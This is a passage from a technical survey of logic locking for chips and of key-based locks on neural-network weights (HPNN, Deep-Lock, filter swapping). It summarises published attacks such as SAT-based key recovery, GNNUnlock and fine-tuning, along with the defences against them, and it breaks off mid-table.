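or 0.99997 for 16 bits. Gates in ordinary circuits rarely come close to this, so the attacker ranks all gates by the difference and inspects the ones at the top. This needs no oracle.

Designers tried to disguise the Anti-SAT block with extra key gates. Attackers responded by running AppSAT and tracking the key bits from round to round. The bits for the extra gates settled on fixed values, but the Anti-SAT bits kept changing because almost any value fit the oracle's outputs. Once attackers knew which bits belonged to the block, they could trace the wires to its final gate.

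The bypass attack leaves the block in place and repairs its errors. A foundry loads any wrong SARLock key, such as 110 in the three-bit example, and adds a comparator that inverts the output again on input 110. The resulting chip is correct on every input. *Hide & Seek* (Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2022) lists SARLock and Anti-SAT among the locks this attack broke. The added circuit grows with each input for which the wrong key gives a wrong output, so the attack is best suited to locks with low output corruption.

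### Stripped-functionality locking

Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues (2017), in *Provably-Secure Logic Locking*, introduced stripped-functionality logic locking, or SFLL, to resist removal. The designer first damages the circuit by inverting its output on certain secret inputs, called protected patterns. A separate restore unit, which contains the key, repairs the damage. In the simplest version, also called TTLock, the only protected pattern is the key itself:

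$$F(x, k) = f(x) \oplus P(x, k^*) \oplus P(x, k).$$

With the correct key, the two point functions cancel. An attacker who removes the restore unit deletes $P(x, k)$ but leaves $P(x, k^*)$, which the design software has merged into the rest of the circuit. The stripped circuit is then wrong on the protected pattern. If there is only one such pattern, the circuit is wrong on just one input in $2^n$, so the attacker still gets a nearly correct circuit.

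TTLock also has one input, $k^*$, for which every wrong key gives the wrong output, so the attack ends as soon as the solver tries it. On average this takes about half of the $2^n$ inputs, but the solver could find it much sooner by luck. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) criticizes SFLL generally for the same weakness, where the average number of rounds grows exponentially with key length but the worst case can be unacceptably low.

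The designer can protect more patterns to corrupt more of the output. One version, SFLL-HD, protects every input that differs from the key in exactly $h$ bits. Another, SFLL-flex, protects a chosen list of $c$ patterns. Liu and colleagues cite the original formulas for SFLL-flex with $b$ specified bits per pattern. A wrong key spoils a fraction $c \cdot 2^{-b}$ of inputs, and the SAT attack succeeds within $q$ rounds with probability

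$$q \cdot 2^{\lceil \log_2 c \rceil - b}.$$

For one 32-bit pattern, the attack needs about 2.1 billion rounds for an even chance of success. With 1,024 patterns, it needs 1,024 times fewer rounds. A wrong key also causes errors 1,024 times as often, but still on only one input in 4.2 million.

### Finding the lock in the netlist

The proofs for SFLL cover attackers who work only from inputs and outputs. An attacker who examines the gates may find the damaged part of the circuit, which depends on the secret key.

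The first structural attacks on SFLL-HD worked only for some values of $h$. FALL relied on mathematical properties of the added logic that hold when $h$ is small compared with the key length. SFLL-HD-Unlocked used linear algebra that fails when $h$ is 4 or less. *GNNUnlock* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) tested both attacks on 192 locked benchmark designs with $h$ at half the key length, and neither attack recovered any keys.

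GNNUnlock finds the added gates with a graph neural network, which treats a circuit as a graph with gates as nodes and wires as connections. The attacker locks other circuits with random keys, labels each gate as original or added, and trains the network on them. For each gate, the network receives the number of connections, the types of gates within two steps, and whether the gate connects directly to a key input. It learns the typical structure of the locking logic, so it can recognise versions that were not in its training data. A second program then corrects mistakes using simple rules. For example, every gate in an Anti-SAT block must depend on the key, so the program removes the "added" label from any gate that does not.

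Alrahis and colleagues report a success rate of 99.24% to 100% on designs locked with Anti-SAT, TTLock and SFLL-HD. With the corrections, the program identified every added gate in all the circuits they tested. The attacker then deletes the restore unit and the damaging logic, which leaves the original design. The attack needs no oracle, but the attacker must know the lock type and, for SFLL-HD, the value of $h$.

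Patnaik and colleagues recovered keys instead of removing the lock. They tested 14 locks with mathematical guarantees against the SAT attack, including nine whose keys nobody had recovered. The 14 included Strong Anti-SAT, Zhou and Zhang's generalised Anti-SAT, and locks that used the high-corruption tree that Shamsi, Meade and colleagues had proposed after AppSAT. Patnaik and colleagues used methods from chip testing and Boolean algebra to recover the key in all 30,000 locked circuits. They did not need an oracle when an academic program had produced the netlist.

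They distinguish a lock's algorithmic security, which concerns inputs and outputs, from its structural security, which concerns the gates. They do not dispute the proofs about query counts, but requiring an exponential number of queries guarantees only algorithmic security. They found that for locks with the secret built into the circuit, structural security also depended on which key the designer had chosen. Earlier, in *SigAttack* (2019), Shen, Li and colleagues had found a signature that revealed the key in most known SAT-resistant locks.

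### Predicting ordinary key gates

Machine learning also works on plain XOR locks. EPIC relied on design software to hide which inverters belonged to the lock, but the software rewrites gates in fairly predictable ways. Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes*, trained neural networks to predict each key bit from the gates around its input. Their attack, SnapShot, predicted 82.6% of key bits correctly on average without an oracle, compared with 50% for guessing.

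Designers then built locks meant to resist machine learning. One of them, TRLL, inserts XOR and XNOR gates so that the type of gate is unrelated to the key bit. In *INSIGHT*, Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik (2024) tested seven such locks, two of which Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, had built into its TestMAX product. An older attack, OMLA, got 49.97% of the key bits right, no better than guessing. Mankali and colleagues redesigned the attack using a tool that shows which nearby gates influence a graph neural network's predictions. The new version got 87.3% of the bits right on average across the seven locks and 88.8% on the two in TestMAX. They ran it on designs as large as a GPS circuit with about 193,000 gates.

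An 87% score on a 128-bit key leaves about 16 bits wrong, so the attacker still wouldn't have a working chip. An attacker who had no idea which bits were wrong would face about $10^{20}$ possibilities. With an oracle, the attacker could quickly determine most of the bits, because they control ordinary key gates that corrupt the output strongly.

### Making each formula hard to solve

The second response to the SAT attack makes the solver's work harder but leaves the number of queries low. A designer might replace several gates with a look-up table, a small memory that stores an output, set by the key, for each combination of inputs. A two-input table needs four key bits and can act as any two-input gate, so an attacker can't tell from the netlist which gate it replaced. Other designs use routing networks, in which the key determines how a large set of wires connects.

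*NNgSAT* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2020) explains why routing networks slow the solver down. When a formula has few conditions per variable, the solver easily finds values that work, and when it has many, the solver quickly reaches contradictions. Formulas with roughly four to six conditions per variable are the hardest, and large routing networks produce such formulas with thousands of variables. Large multipliers have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues object that these blocks usually take too much chip area to be practical.

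Azar and colleagues trained a neural network on formulas from small locked circuits, then used its predictions to help an ordinary solver when it got stuck. Their attack unlocked 93.5% of the circuits on which the original SAT attack had failed.

Hu and colleagues at Synopsys questioned the assumption behind both kinds of lock that an attacker needs one key that works on every input. In the three-bit SARLock example, key 110 is wrong only on input 110, so it works on all inputs that start with 0. Key 000 works on all inputs that start with 1. An attacker can add a switch that applies 110 when the first input bit is 0 and 000 when it is 1. The circuit is then correct on every input, although both keys are wrong. Anyone who knows how SARLock works can choose these two keys without querying an oracle.

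For other locks, Hu and colleagues split the inputs according to the values of up to four chosen bits, which gives as many as 16 groups. They simplify the circuit for each group, since some inputs are now constant, and run a separate SAT attack on each one. They tested this on eight benchmark circuits with look-up tables and a 156-bit key. Some of the results, in seconds, were:

| Circuit | Ordinary SAT attack | Slowest of 16 parallel attacks |
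|---|---|---|
| c880 | 42,312 | 170 |
| c2670 | 91,403 | 57,304 |
| c3540 | 158,416 | 560 |
| c7552 | 48,815 | 544 |

On c3540, the attack took nine minutes instead of 44 hours. For six of the eight circuits, running all 16 parts one after another would still have been faster than the original attack, so the gain did not come only from using more processors. But on c5315, the slowest part took more than three times as long as the original attack. On SARLock with a 12-bit key, each of the 16 parts needed 255 queries, so the total number of queries barely changed and the attacker saved time only by running the parts in parallel.

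### What designers can prove

*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* gave an early formal definition of security in 2017. Under this definition, a locked circuit is secure if it could have come from any of the functions that its possible keys produce, so its structure doesn't favor any key. The paper's locking method, Meerkat, meets the definition and resists an attack that tries different keys, redesigns the circuit for each and looks for the closest match to the locked netlist. The proof depends on assumptions about which functions the designer might have wanted, and it remained an open question whether a lock could meet the definition under more general assumptions.

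Beerel and colleagues proved that universal circuits satisfy their stricter definition. A universal circuit can compute any function up to a certain size, and the key determines which one. The netlist is the same for every function of that size, so it contains no trace of the original. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues note that using programmable hardware of this kind for a whole chip gives up the speed and energy savings that make custom chips worthwhile. Beerel and colleagues also proved that any improvement on universal circuits must rely on cryptographic assumptions.

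In 2019, Zhou, Rezaei and Shen argued in *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption* that structural analysis can defeat all the newer locks unless the designer applies a provable form of obfuscation, and that nobody had one for logic circuits. They also offered results towards resolving the trilemma.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Paradigm Shift* (2019) argues that researchers had created part of the problem by insisting on locks that add very little circuitry. It presents a simple lock with provable security and more than 99% corruption for designers who accept a larger circuit. The learning-theory bound still applies, however large the circuit. If every wrong key corrupted 99% of outputs, a few random queries would rule out nearly all the wrong keys, so the protection would have to come from the difficulty of computing the right one.

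### Closing the test interface

Defenders also argue that real attackers lack the access that the SAT attack needs. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that genuine chip vendors never leave the scan chain open, or at least require authentication to use it. Some designers lock the scan chain itself by placing XOR gates between its registers, which invert bits in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A test company can still check the chips using test patterns that the designer has altered to match the inversions.

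*ScanSAT* (Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues, 2019) showed that this kind of scan lock adds little protection. Each bit passes through a fixed set of XOR gates on its way to a register, and it arrives inverted only if the gates invert it an odd number of times. In the paper's example with six registers and the key 111, three of the six bits arrive inverted. The attacker can therefore redraw the scan lock as an ordinary circuit with XOR gates on its inputs and outputs, then run the SAT attack on that circuit. The attack recovered the key in every test, even when the scheme changed the key periodically. It also unlocked designs that combined a scan lock with an ordinary logic lock.

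ScanSAT does not work if the designer physically disables the scan pins, leaves some registers out of the scan chain or blocks the test mode. Alrahis and colleagues note that a separate attack had already broken one design that blocks the test mode. These measures make oracle-guided attacks harder, but they do not protect against GNNUnlock, SnapShot or INSIGHT, which need only the netlist.

Sisejkovic and colleagues also point to research in which attackers with physical access to an activated chip obtained the key despite tamper-proof memory. If that is practical, a thief who can buy a chip doesn't need the SAT attack, and locking mainly protects a design during its first production run, before working chips are on sale. A dishonest foundry would also benefit most from an oracle-less attack during this period.

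### The cost of piracy

A lock that eventually fails could still be worthwhile if opening it costs more than designing a competing chip. The published attacks need little computing power. Alrahis and colleagues trained GNNUnlock on one graphics card with 5 gigabytes of memory, and Hu and colleagues used a 16-core server. The attacker has other expenses, such as extracting the netlist. A foundry that recovers the key can sell the chips it already makes, but a foundry that removes or bypasses the lock has to change the layout and pay for new manufacturing masks.

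Key length is a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. On seven of eight published benchmarks with 32-bit keys, Thornton found that a typical random query ruled out 87% to 100% of a sample of keys. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting the number of queries and the attack's running time rather than key length.

### Locks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs no longer use a single fixed key. *K-Gate Lock* (2025) requires the user to supply several keys in the right sequence, each matched to certain inputs. The method locks only selected gates because assigning keys to every input combination of a whole circuit would be impractical. Even the small benchmark c432 has about 69 billion combinations.

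Other locks borrow from cryptography. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) adds small ciphers to the lock because both SARLock-style and TTLock-style designs fail under structural analysis. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) studies locks that use a keystream, a changing sequence of key bits, and treats structural traces and approximate attacks as the main threats.

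*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) tests a new scheme only against attackers without an oracle and leaves oracle-guided attacks to future work. It argues that resisting these weaker attackers is the more basic requirement because more people can carry out an attack that needs no oracle. Until someone tests the scheme against oracle-guided attacks, there is no evidence that it would stop a thief who buys a working chip and has access to its scan chain.

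## The first locked networks, 2020 to 2022

Researchers began to lock neural networks in 2020, five years after the SAT attack broke most circuit locks. Earlier work had mainly tried to hide a network's structure. One method from 2018 did this by training a shallower network to imitate the original. But *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who obtained the imitation could run it with no loss of accuracy. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) adds that the structure is rarely the valuable part, since most companies use published architectures and their networks differ only in the trained weights.

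The new schemes therefore made the weights depend on a key. HPNN does this during training, while Deep-Lock and the method of Goldstein and colleagues scramble the weights of a trained network.

### Training a network around its key

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) introduced HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network. The owner publishes the trained weights on an open platform, but only chips that hold the key can run the model properly. Li and colleagues compare such a chip and its key to a licence, and note that the owner can publish later updates to the weights the same way.

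With key bit $K$, the value that enters a protected neuron's ReLU is

$$z = (-1)^K (Ax + b).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, $A$ holds the neuron's weights and $b$ is its bias. Training changes only the weights and biases, not the key.

Training consists of many small steps, each of which changes the weights slightly to reduce the model's error. Let $g$ be the rate at which the error grows as $z$ grows, and let $\eta$ be the step size. The chain rule of calculus gives the change to the neuron's weights:

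$$A \leftarrow A - \eta\,(-1)^K g\,x.$$

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4), $g$ is −0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so the error falls if $z$ rises. With $K = 0$, the step adds 0.15 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second. With $K = 1$, it subtracts the same amounts, because the hardware reverses the sign of the result. Either way, $z$ rises by 1.25. After thousands of such steps, a neuron with $K = 1$ has weights that work only if something reverses the sign of its result.

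Li (2023), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*, proves that flipping one key bit in HPNN has the same effect as negating only the weights and bias of the neuron it controls. A thief who deletes the flipping step is therefore guessing that the key is all zeros. This is why HPNN resists the simple removal that defeats a lock on the input pixels.

The same lemma implies that the owner does not need to train with the key. The owner could train an ordinary network, choose a key afterwards, and negate the weights and bias of every protected neuron whose key bit is 1. Chips with the key would reverse those signs again and compute the original function exactly. The published weights would also look no different from weights trained with the key. If two training runs start a neuron with opposite weights and use opposite key bits, the weights stay opposite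 at every step, and the usual random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

One of Goldstein and colleagues' objections to HPNN is that it scales badly, because a provider who wants a separate key for each customer has to retrain every model for every key. With Li's lemma, the provider can avoid this retraining by changing signs to change the key.

### A network with two protected neurons

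A network with two hidden neurons can measure how far apart two numbers are. One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and the output is their sum. ReLU replaces the negative difference with zero, so the output is $|x_1 - x_2|$.

If the key is 01, the first neuron has $K = 0$ and keeps its natural weights, 1 and −1. The second neuron's natural weights are −1 and 1, but it has $K = 1$, so training gives it their negatives, 1 and −1. The published file contains two identical neurons, and only the key distinguishes them. The table shows the output under each key for two inputs.

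| Key | Input (5, 2) | Input (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 01 (the owner's) | 3 | 3 |
| 00 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

With key 00, both neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$. On the input (5, 2), each outputs 3, so the sum is 6 instead of 3. On (2, 5), each receives −3 and outputs 0, so the sum is 0 instead of 3. With key 11, the sum is 0 on (5, 2) and 6 on (2, 5).

Key 10 is not the owner's key, but it works perfectly. It swaps the roles of the two neurons, which doesn't change the output because the output layer adds their results. An attacker who found this key would have recovered the function, but the fidelity would be 0% because both bits are wrong. This can happen only when neurons mirror each other exactly, so it should be rare in large trained networks.

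### Flipping units and shared bits

Li describes flipping units inside the accelerator, the chip or part of a chip that runs the network. Each unit sits just before a ReLU and receives the neuron's value and a key bit from the key store. If the chip stores numbers in floating point, a unit needs only one XOR gate on the sign bit to flip the value's sign, so it closely resembles an EPIC key gate.

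Li and colleagues describe HPNN as protecting a small subset of the hidden neurons and assigning each protected neuron its own key bit. By their account, a 64-bit key protects 64 neurons, however large the network is. A hardware designer could make the same key protect more. An accelerator computes a large layer in batches on the same circuits, so a flipping unit attached to one of those circuits could apply its bit to every neuron computed there. A wrong key would then damage much more of the network, but an attacker who worked out the bit for any one neuron would know it for all the others that share it.

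Published results for sign-flipping locks differ widely. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22% to 80.17% across several architectures and benchmark datasets. A ten-class classifier that normally scores 90% loses 80 percentage points if it falls to random guessing. Yet the 18-layer classifier that Li and colleagues locked with 64 bits lost no accuracy under random wrong keys. The number of neurons the key affects could explain the difference, because a sign flip ruins only one neuron's contribution and a large network has many others that carry similar information.

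As with EPIC, all chips that run the same published file need the same key, so one leaked key unlocks the model for everyone who has downloaded it.

### Encrypting each weight

Deep-Lock locks a network after training, without changing its structure. It uses the S-box and key schedule from AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The S-box is a fixed public table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The key schedule expands a short master key into a longer series of round keys.

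The owner chooses a master key and runs the key schedule to get a separate key $k_i$ for each weight or bias $w_i$. The owner then writes $w_i$ in binary, combines it with $k_i$ by XOR and looks up the result in the S-box $S$:

$$w_i' = S[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,].$$

The device stores $w_i'$, which looks like an ordinary number but has no useful relation to the original. To run the model, the device regenerates $k_i$ from the master key and reverses the two operations:

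$$w_i = S^{-1}[\,w_i'\,] \oplus k_i.$$

For example, if a weight byte is 01010111 and the key byte is 00000100, their XOR is 01010011, which the AES table replaces with 11101101. To recover the weight byte, the device looks up 11101101 in the inverse table, gets 01010011, and XORs that with the key byte.

Alam and colleagues tested the lock on three small image classifiers, each with ten classes, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The wrong-key figures are averages over 100 random keys.

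| Dataset | Weights and biases | Unlocked or right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86,166 | 99.22% | 9.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 180,438 | 90.99% | 10.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | 77.78% | 9.97% |

The right key restores the original accuracy exactly because decryption returns every weight bit for bit. With a wrong key, accuracy falls to roughly chance. Deep-Lock corrupts the output more reliably than a lock on a few dozen neurons because a wrong master key changes nearly every weight in the network, and the changes can be huge. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one bit of the number 0.5 can turn it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

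Alam and colleagues timed single predictions on a 56-core server and found that decryption caused no significant slowdown on the two smaller networks, but a larger slowdown on the CIFAR-10 network. The device decrypts every parameter for every query, so the CIFAR-10 network requires about 1.25 million decryptions per prediction. The test software did them one after another, and Alam and colleagues expected dedicated hardware to do them in parallel. They do not state the length of the master key, but AES accepts keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

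Alam, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *NN-Lock*, published an extended version of the scheme in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery.

### What the S-box contributes

Alam and colleagues present the use of established cryptographic parts as an advantage over HPNN. But the S-box in Deep-Lock adds little, because it is public and comes last. An attacker can look up every stored value in the inverse table and get

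$$S^{-1}[\,w_i'\,] = w_i \oplus k_i$$

without knowing any key. What remains is a plain XOR between each weight and its round key. In AES, by contrast, the cipher applies the S-box ten or more times, mixes the bytes between rounds and adds one more round key at the very end, so an attacker cannot peel off the last substitution.

The lock's security then depends on whether the attacker can predict the round keys, and the AES key schedule was not designed to produce a long stream of unpredictable bits. For a 128-bit master key, it normally yields 176 bytes, enough for 44 weights of 32 bits each. The smallest network in the tests has almost two thousand times as many weights. Deep-Lock's algorithm does not specify whether the schedule repeats its keys or continues past its usual end.

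Both choices would be weaknesses if an attacker knew a few of the original weights. The AES schedule is reversible, so anyone who has four consecutive 32-bit words of a 128-bit schedule can calculate all the others. Four neighbouring weights could therefore reveal the master key. An attacker might know these weights if the owner had started from a public model and left some layers unchanged, or had set unimportant weights to exactly zero to save space. Alam and colleagues tested whether an attacker could retrain the locked network, but not whether known weights would reveal the key. A standard stream cipher also combines data with key bits by XOR, but it would avoid the problem because it is designed to keep the rest of the stream secret even when an attacker knows part of it.

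### Where the plain weights are

Alam and colleagues contrast Deep-Lock with product keys for commercial software. A program checks its product key once, and attackers have well-known ways to skip the check. Once the program has accepted the key, the unlocked model stays in memory, where a thief can copy it. With Deep-Lock, the user or the device has to supply the master key for every query. A wrong key produces wrong weights, so there is no separate check to skip.

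Alam and colleagues conclude that the unlocked model never remains in memory, but the device still needs the decrypted weight for each multiplication. If ordinary software does the decryption, as in their tests, the decrypted weights pass through ordinary memory during each query. Sun and colleagues copied encrypted app models while they were decrypted in memory. An attacker who can pause a Deep-Lock query could do the same, and would not need the master key afterwards.

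The scheme keeps the master key in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys without revealing them. TPMs are far too slow to decrypt a million weights for each prediction, so the main processor or the accelerator has to decrypt them and must receive the round keys to do so. A safe version of Deep-Lock therefore needs an accelerator that decrypts each weight internally, uses it and discards it. In the cloud version, the owner gives the customer both the key and access to the locked model, so the lock protects the model from strangers but not from that customer.

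### Rearranging the filters

Sandip Kundu of the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked on both Deep-Lock and the method of Goldstein and colleagues. The latter only moves the weights, leaving each one readable, so its key is a permutation key. *Chaotic Weights* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier, related approach that uses a chaotic map, a formula that sends neighbouring positions far apart, to decide where the weights go.

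Goldstein and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Each layer has many filters, small grids of weights that each respond to a pattern such as an edge. The next layer works correctly only if the filters' results arrive in a particular order. If two filters are swapped, the next layer combines the wrong results, and the error grows through later layers.

The owner lists pairs of filters for each layer and assigns a key bit to each pair. If the bit is 1, the owner swaps the two filters. All layers share one key, so a 128-bit key controls up to 128 swaps in each layer. The list of pairs can be public because only the key shows which pairs were swapped.

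Suppose a layer has filters A, B, C and D, and the list contains three pairs of positions: 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. With the key 101, the owner makes the first and third swaps, which turn ABCD into CBAD and then into BCAD. An authorised device makes the same swaps in reverse order and gets ABCD back. A thief who tries the key 100 swaps only positions 1 and 3 and gets ACBD, which has A and D in their original positions even though the key is wrong.

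The scheme needs no training, so a provider can give each customer a differently scrambled model. The customer's device generates a public key. The provider scrambles the model with a new random key, encrypts the scrambled model, and uses the device's public key to encrypt everything the device needs to reverse both steps. This resembles EPIC's activation procedure, except that a leaked key unlocks only one customer's copy.

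Goldstein and colleagues describe the hardware only in principle and report no measured overhead. Phone and server accelerators from Arm, Samsung and Google already contain units that decompress or reorder weights as they arrive from memory. In the proposed design, such a unit also reads the list of pairs and uses a key in a protected register to determine which pairs to swap back. Because the manufacturers had not published details of these units, Goldstein and colleagues could not work out a full implementation.

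### Keeping wrong answers plausible

Goldstein and colleagues wanted a lock that makes the model less accurate under a wrong key but keeps the overall mix of answers normal, so that a thief does not suspect anything. Most lock designers want a wrong key to ruin the output as visibly as possible. Goldstein and colleagues thought this could be a mistake, because a thief who sees a classifier answer "goldfish" to half of all pictures will realize it is locked and start looking for the key.

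They tried three kinds of swap on AlexNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50, networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Swapping whole filters lowered accuracy the most. Swapping single rows or columns of weights within a filter lowered it by at most 2% with keys of up to 64 bits, and by up to 10% with 128 bits. A hybrid used 20 bits of a 128-bit key for filters and the other 108 for rows or columns. The table shows how much accuracy fell with filter swaps and with the hybrid that used rows.

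| Network | Filter swaps, 32 bits | Hybrid with rows, 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.68% | 17.73% |
| ResNet18 | 16.96% | 31.47% |
| ResNet50 | 61.64% | 35.38% |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which filters a random key swaps. ResNet18 lost more accuracy under the hybrid than with 32 bits of filter swaps, although the hybrid swaps fewer filters. Goldstein and colleagues found the first layer especially sensitive, so one extra swap there can reduce accuracy more than many swaps elsewhere.

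To measure how suspicious the answers look, they defined a perturbation rate. Let $c_i$ be the number of times that class $i$ should come up in a test, $d_i$ the number of times that the locked model chooses it, and $T$ the total number of predictions. Then

$$\text{perturbation rate} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - d_i)^2}}{T}.$$

On AlexNet, swapping filters gave rates above 22% even with the shortest key, while swapping rows or columns gave rates below 1.7%. Goldstein and colleagues consider the hybrid, which reached 18.48% at most, the best compromise. They also measured 18% for HPNN on a four-layer network for MNIST digits, and they criticise HPNN for disturbing the output so strongly.

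This comparison is unfair to HPNN, because the rate depends on the number of classes. A locked model that never chooses half of the classes and chooses the other half twice as often as it should has a perturbation rate of about 32% on the ten classes of MNIST, but only about 3% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A rate of 18% therefore means much more lopsided answers on ImageNet than on MNIST. On an ImageNet test set with equal numbers of each class, a rate of 18.48% is possible only if the model gives at least one class more than 3% of all its answers, over 30 times the proper share. A thief who counted the answers would probably notice. Row and column swaps do hide the lock, but they leave the model nearly as accurate as before, so the thief has less reason to care about the lock.

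### Searching for the swap key

Goldstein and colleagues also attacked their own lock. Their first attack starts from a random 128-bit key and flips one bit at a time. After each flip, it measures the model's accuracy on labelled test images, keeps the flip if accuracy rises and undoes it otherwise. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps on each network.

Accuracy rose at first and then stopped improving because different swaps can involve the same filter. In the four-filter example, the first and third pairs both include position 1, so the effect of one bit depends on the other. Setting one bit correctly may lower accuracy until a second bit is also correct, and a search that rejects every drop in accuracy cannot get past this point. Interfering key gates in circuits had the same purpose.

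The second attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate keys, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. It used ten candidates and ran for 200 generations. Goldstein and colleagues did not search for better settings because each trial took so much computing time.

Neither attack found the key, and models locked with filter swaps stayed well below their original accuracy. The hybrid lock gave much weaker protection. The bit-by-bit search brought the hybrid version of ResNet18 to within 8.8% of its original accuracy, and the genetic algorithm brought AlexNet to within about 4%. Goldstein and colleagues count these results as a success for the lock because the key remained secret, but for an owner who fears piracy the results look more like a failure, since a thief could sell a model that is about 4% less accurate.

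Goldstein and colleagues argue that a real attacker would have less than a tenth of the test data they used. That would slow the search only a little, because an attacker can estimate a model's accuracy to within about two percentage points from 2,500 labelled images, which is 5% of the ImageNet validation set.

Pruning made the lock stronger. It removes the weights that contribute least, and in these tests it could remove more than 59% of the weights while adding less than 1% error. The bit-by-bit search made less progress on pruned networks, particularly on the two ResNets with 128-bit keys. In an unpruned network, many swaps exchange weights that hardly matter, so an attacker can get those key bits wrong without losing accuracy. The 18-layer network that still worked with wrong HPNN keys probably also had many such weights.

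### What each lock has to trust

All three schemes assume that nobody can read the key from the hardware. They differ in what else the hardware has to hide.

With Deep-Lock, the accelerator has to hide the decrypted weights, because a thief who copies them has the complete model. With the swapping scheme, it only has to hide the order of the weights, because their values are public. But an attacker who sees the order in which the accelerator uses the filters can undo the swaps without the key. Goldstein and colleagues take this risk seriously because large models do not fit in a chip's memory. ResNet50 takes up about 98 megabytes, while Tesla's self-driving chip has 32 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the accelerator has to move weights in and out of external memory, where an attacker with a probe can read them.

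They therefore recommend encrypting everything that leaves the chip. Memory transfers data at more than 80 gigabits per second. The fastest AES circuit they cite handles about 150 but takes up a lot of chip area. For cheaper devices, they suggest PRINCE, a lightweight cipher whose circuits are 14 to 16 times smaller. With this encryption in place, the swaps are only a second layer of defence, as Goldstein and colleagues describe them.

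HPNN's chip computes directly with the published weights, so it has to hide the values that pass between layers. Anyone who knows a layer's inputs can use the weights to calculate what each neuron should produce before the flip, then compare that with the neuron's actual output to see whether the chip reversed the sign. An accelerator that writes these outputs to unencrypted memory therefore reveals the key one neuron at a time.

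Alam et al. and Goldstein et al. ran tests with attackers who had labelled data but no oracle. In 2024, Li et al. showed that an attacker with an oracle could recover HPNN's key.

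## Getting a usable model without the key, 2019 to 2023

A circuit usually has to be exactly right, because a processor that gets one addition in a thousand wrong will soon crash, and training can't fix it. A neural network makes mistakes even with the right key, so a copy that is two percentage points less accurate may be worth almost as much as the original. A thief with some labelled examples can also repair a damaged network by training it further.

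The contrast has exceptions, because some hardware tolerates errors too. The dissertation *Design Techniques for Enhancing Hardware-Oriented Security Using Obfuscation* describes an attack that finds an approximate key for a locked many-core processor without using a working chip. Using this key, the processor runs applications with almost no errors.

Some locked networks, such as those in which Goldstein and colleagues swapped only rows or columns of weights, hardly need repair. When a lock does more damage, attackers usually fine-tune the network.

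### How fine-tuning works

The attacker needs neither the key nor an oracle:

1. Load the locked weights into an ordinary network with the same architecture. For HPNN, which reverses the signs of some neurons' values, this means leaving out the reversals.
2. Collect labelled examples. Researchers often allow the attacker up to 10% of the original training set.
3. Train the network on these examples in small steps, so that it keeps whatever is still useful in the weights.
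4. Stop when accuracy on a few held-back examples no longer rises.

The accuracy of the result means little by itself, because the attacker could have trained a fresh network on the same examples. The proper comparison is a network with the same architecture, random starting weights, the same data and the same amount of computation. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the original's advantage that the thief has recovered is

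$$\frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{fresh}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Suppose the original scores 90% and the fine-tuned copy scores 82%. If a fresh network scores 80%, the stolen weights gave the thief a fifth of the original's advantage over a fresh network. If a fresh network scores only 60%, they gave the thief almost three quarters of that advantage, and the lock has mostly failed.

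Locked weights can even be a worse starting point than random ones. In the two-neuron HPNN network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, the published file contains two identical neurons, and the output layer adds their results. Without the key, training changes both neurons in the same way, so they stay identical. Together they can only do what one ReLU does, which is to stay constant on one side of a line and change on the other. The function $|x_1 - x_2|$ rises on both sides, so fine-tuning from this file can't produce it. Large networks rarely contain identical neurons, but the example shows why an attacker should also try training from random weights.

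### What the fine-tuning tests found

Chakraborty and colleagues report that HPNN is robust against fine-tuning, and Alam and colleagues report the same for Deep-Lock. The Deep-Lock result is expected, because its encrypted weights give training no useful starting point. A thief can discard the weights and train a network from scratch, so no lock can keep the thief's accuracy below what that network would reach.

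A thief can use much more of an HPNN model than of a Deep-Lock model, because the unprotected neurons keep their true weights and the protected neurons' weights are correct apart from their sign. Robustness is therefore a stronger claim for HPNN than for Deep-Lock, and it holds only if a fine-tuned copy does little better than a network trained from scratch.

Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, give detailed figures for another lock that encrypts weights. The lock derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the user's device and uses that key to rearrange the weights and change their values. In one experiment, they encrypted different parts of a five-layer convolutional network and fine-tuned it on 10% of the training data, or 6,000 images.

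| Encrypted part | Encrypted parameters | MNIST after fine-tuning | Fashion-MNIST after fine-tuning |
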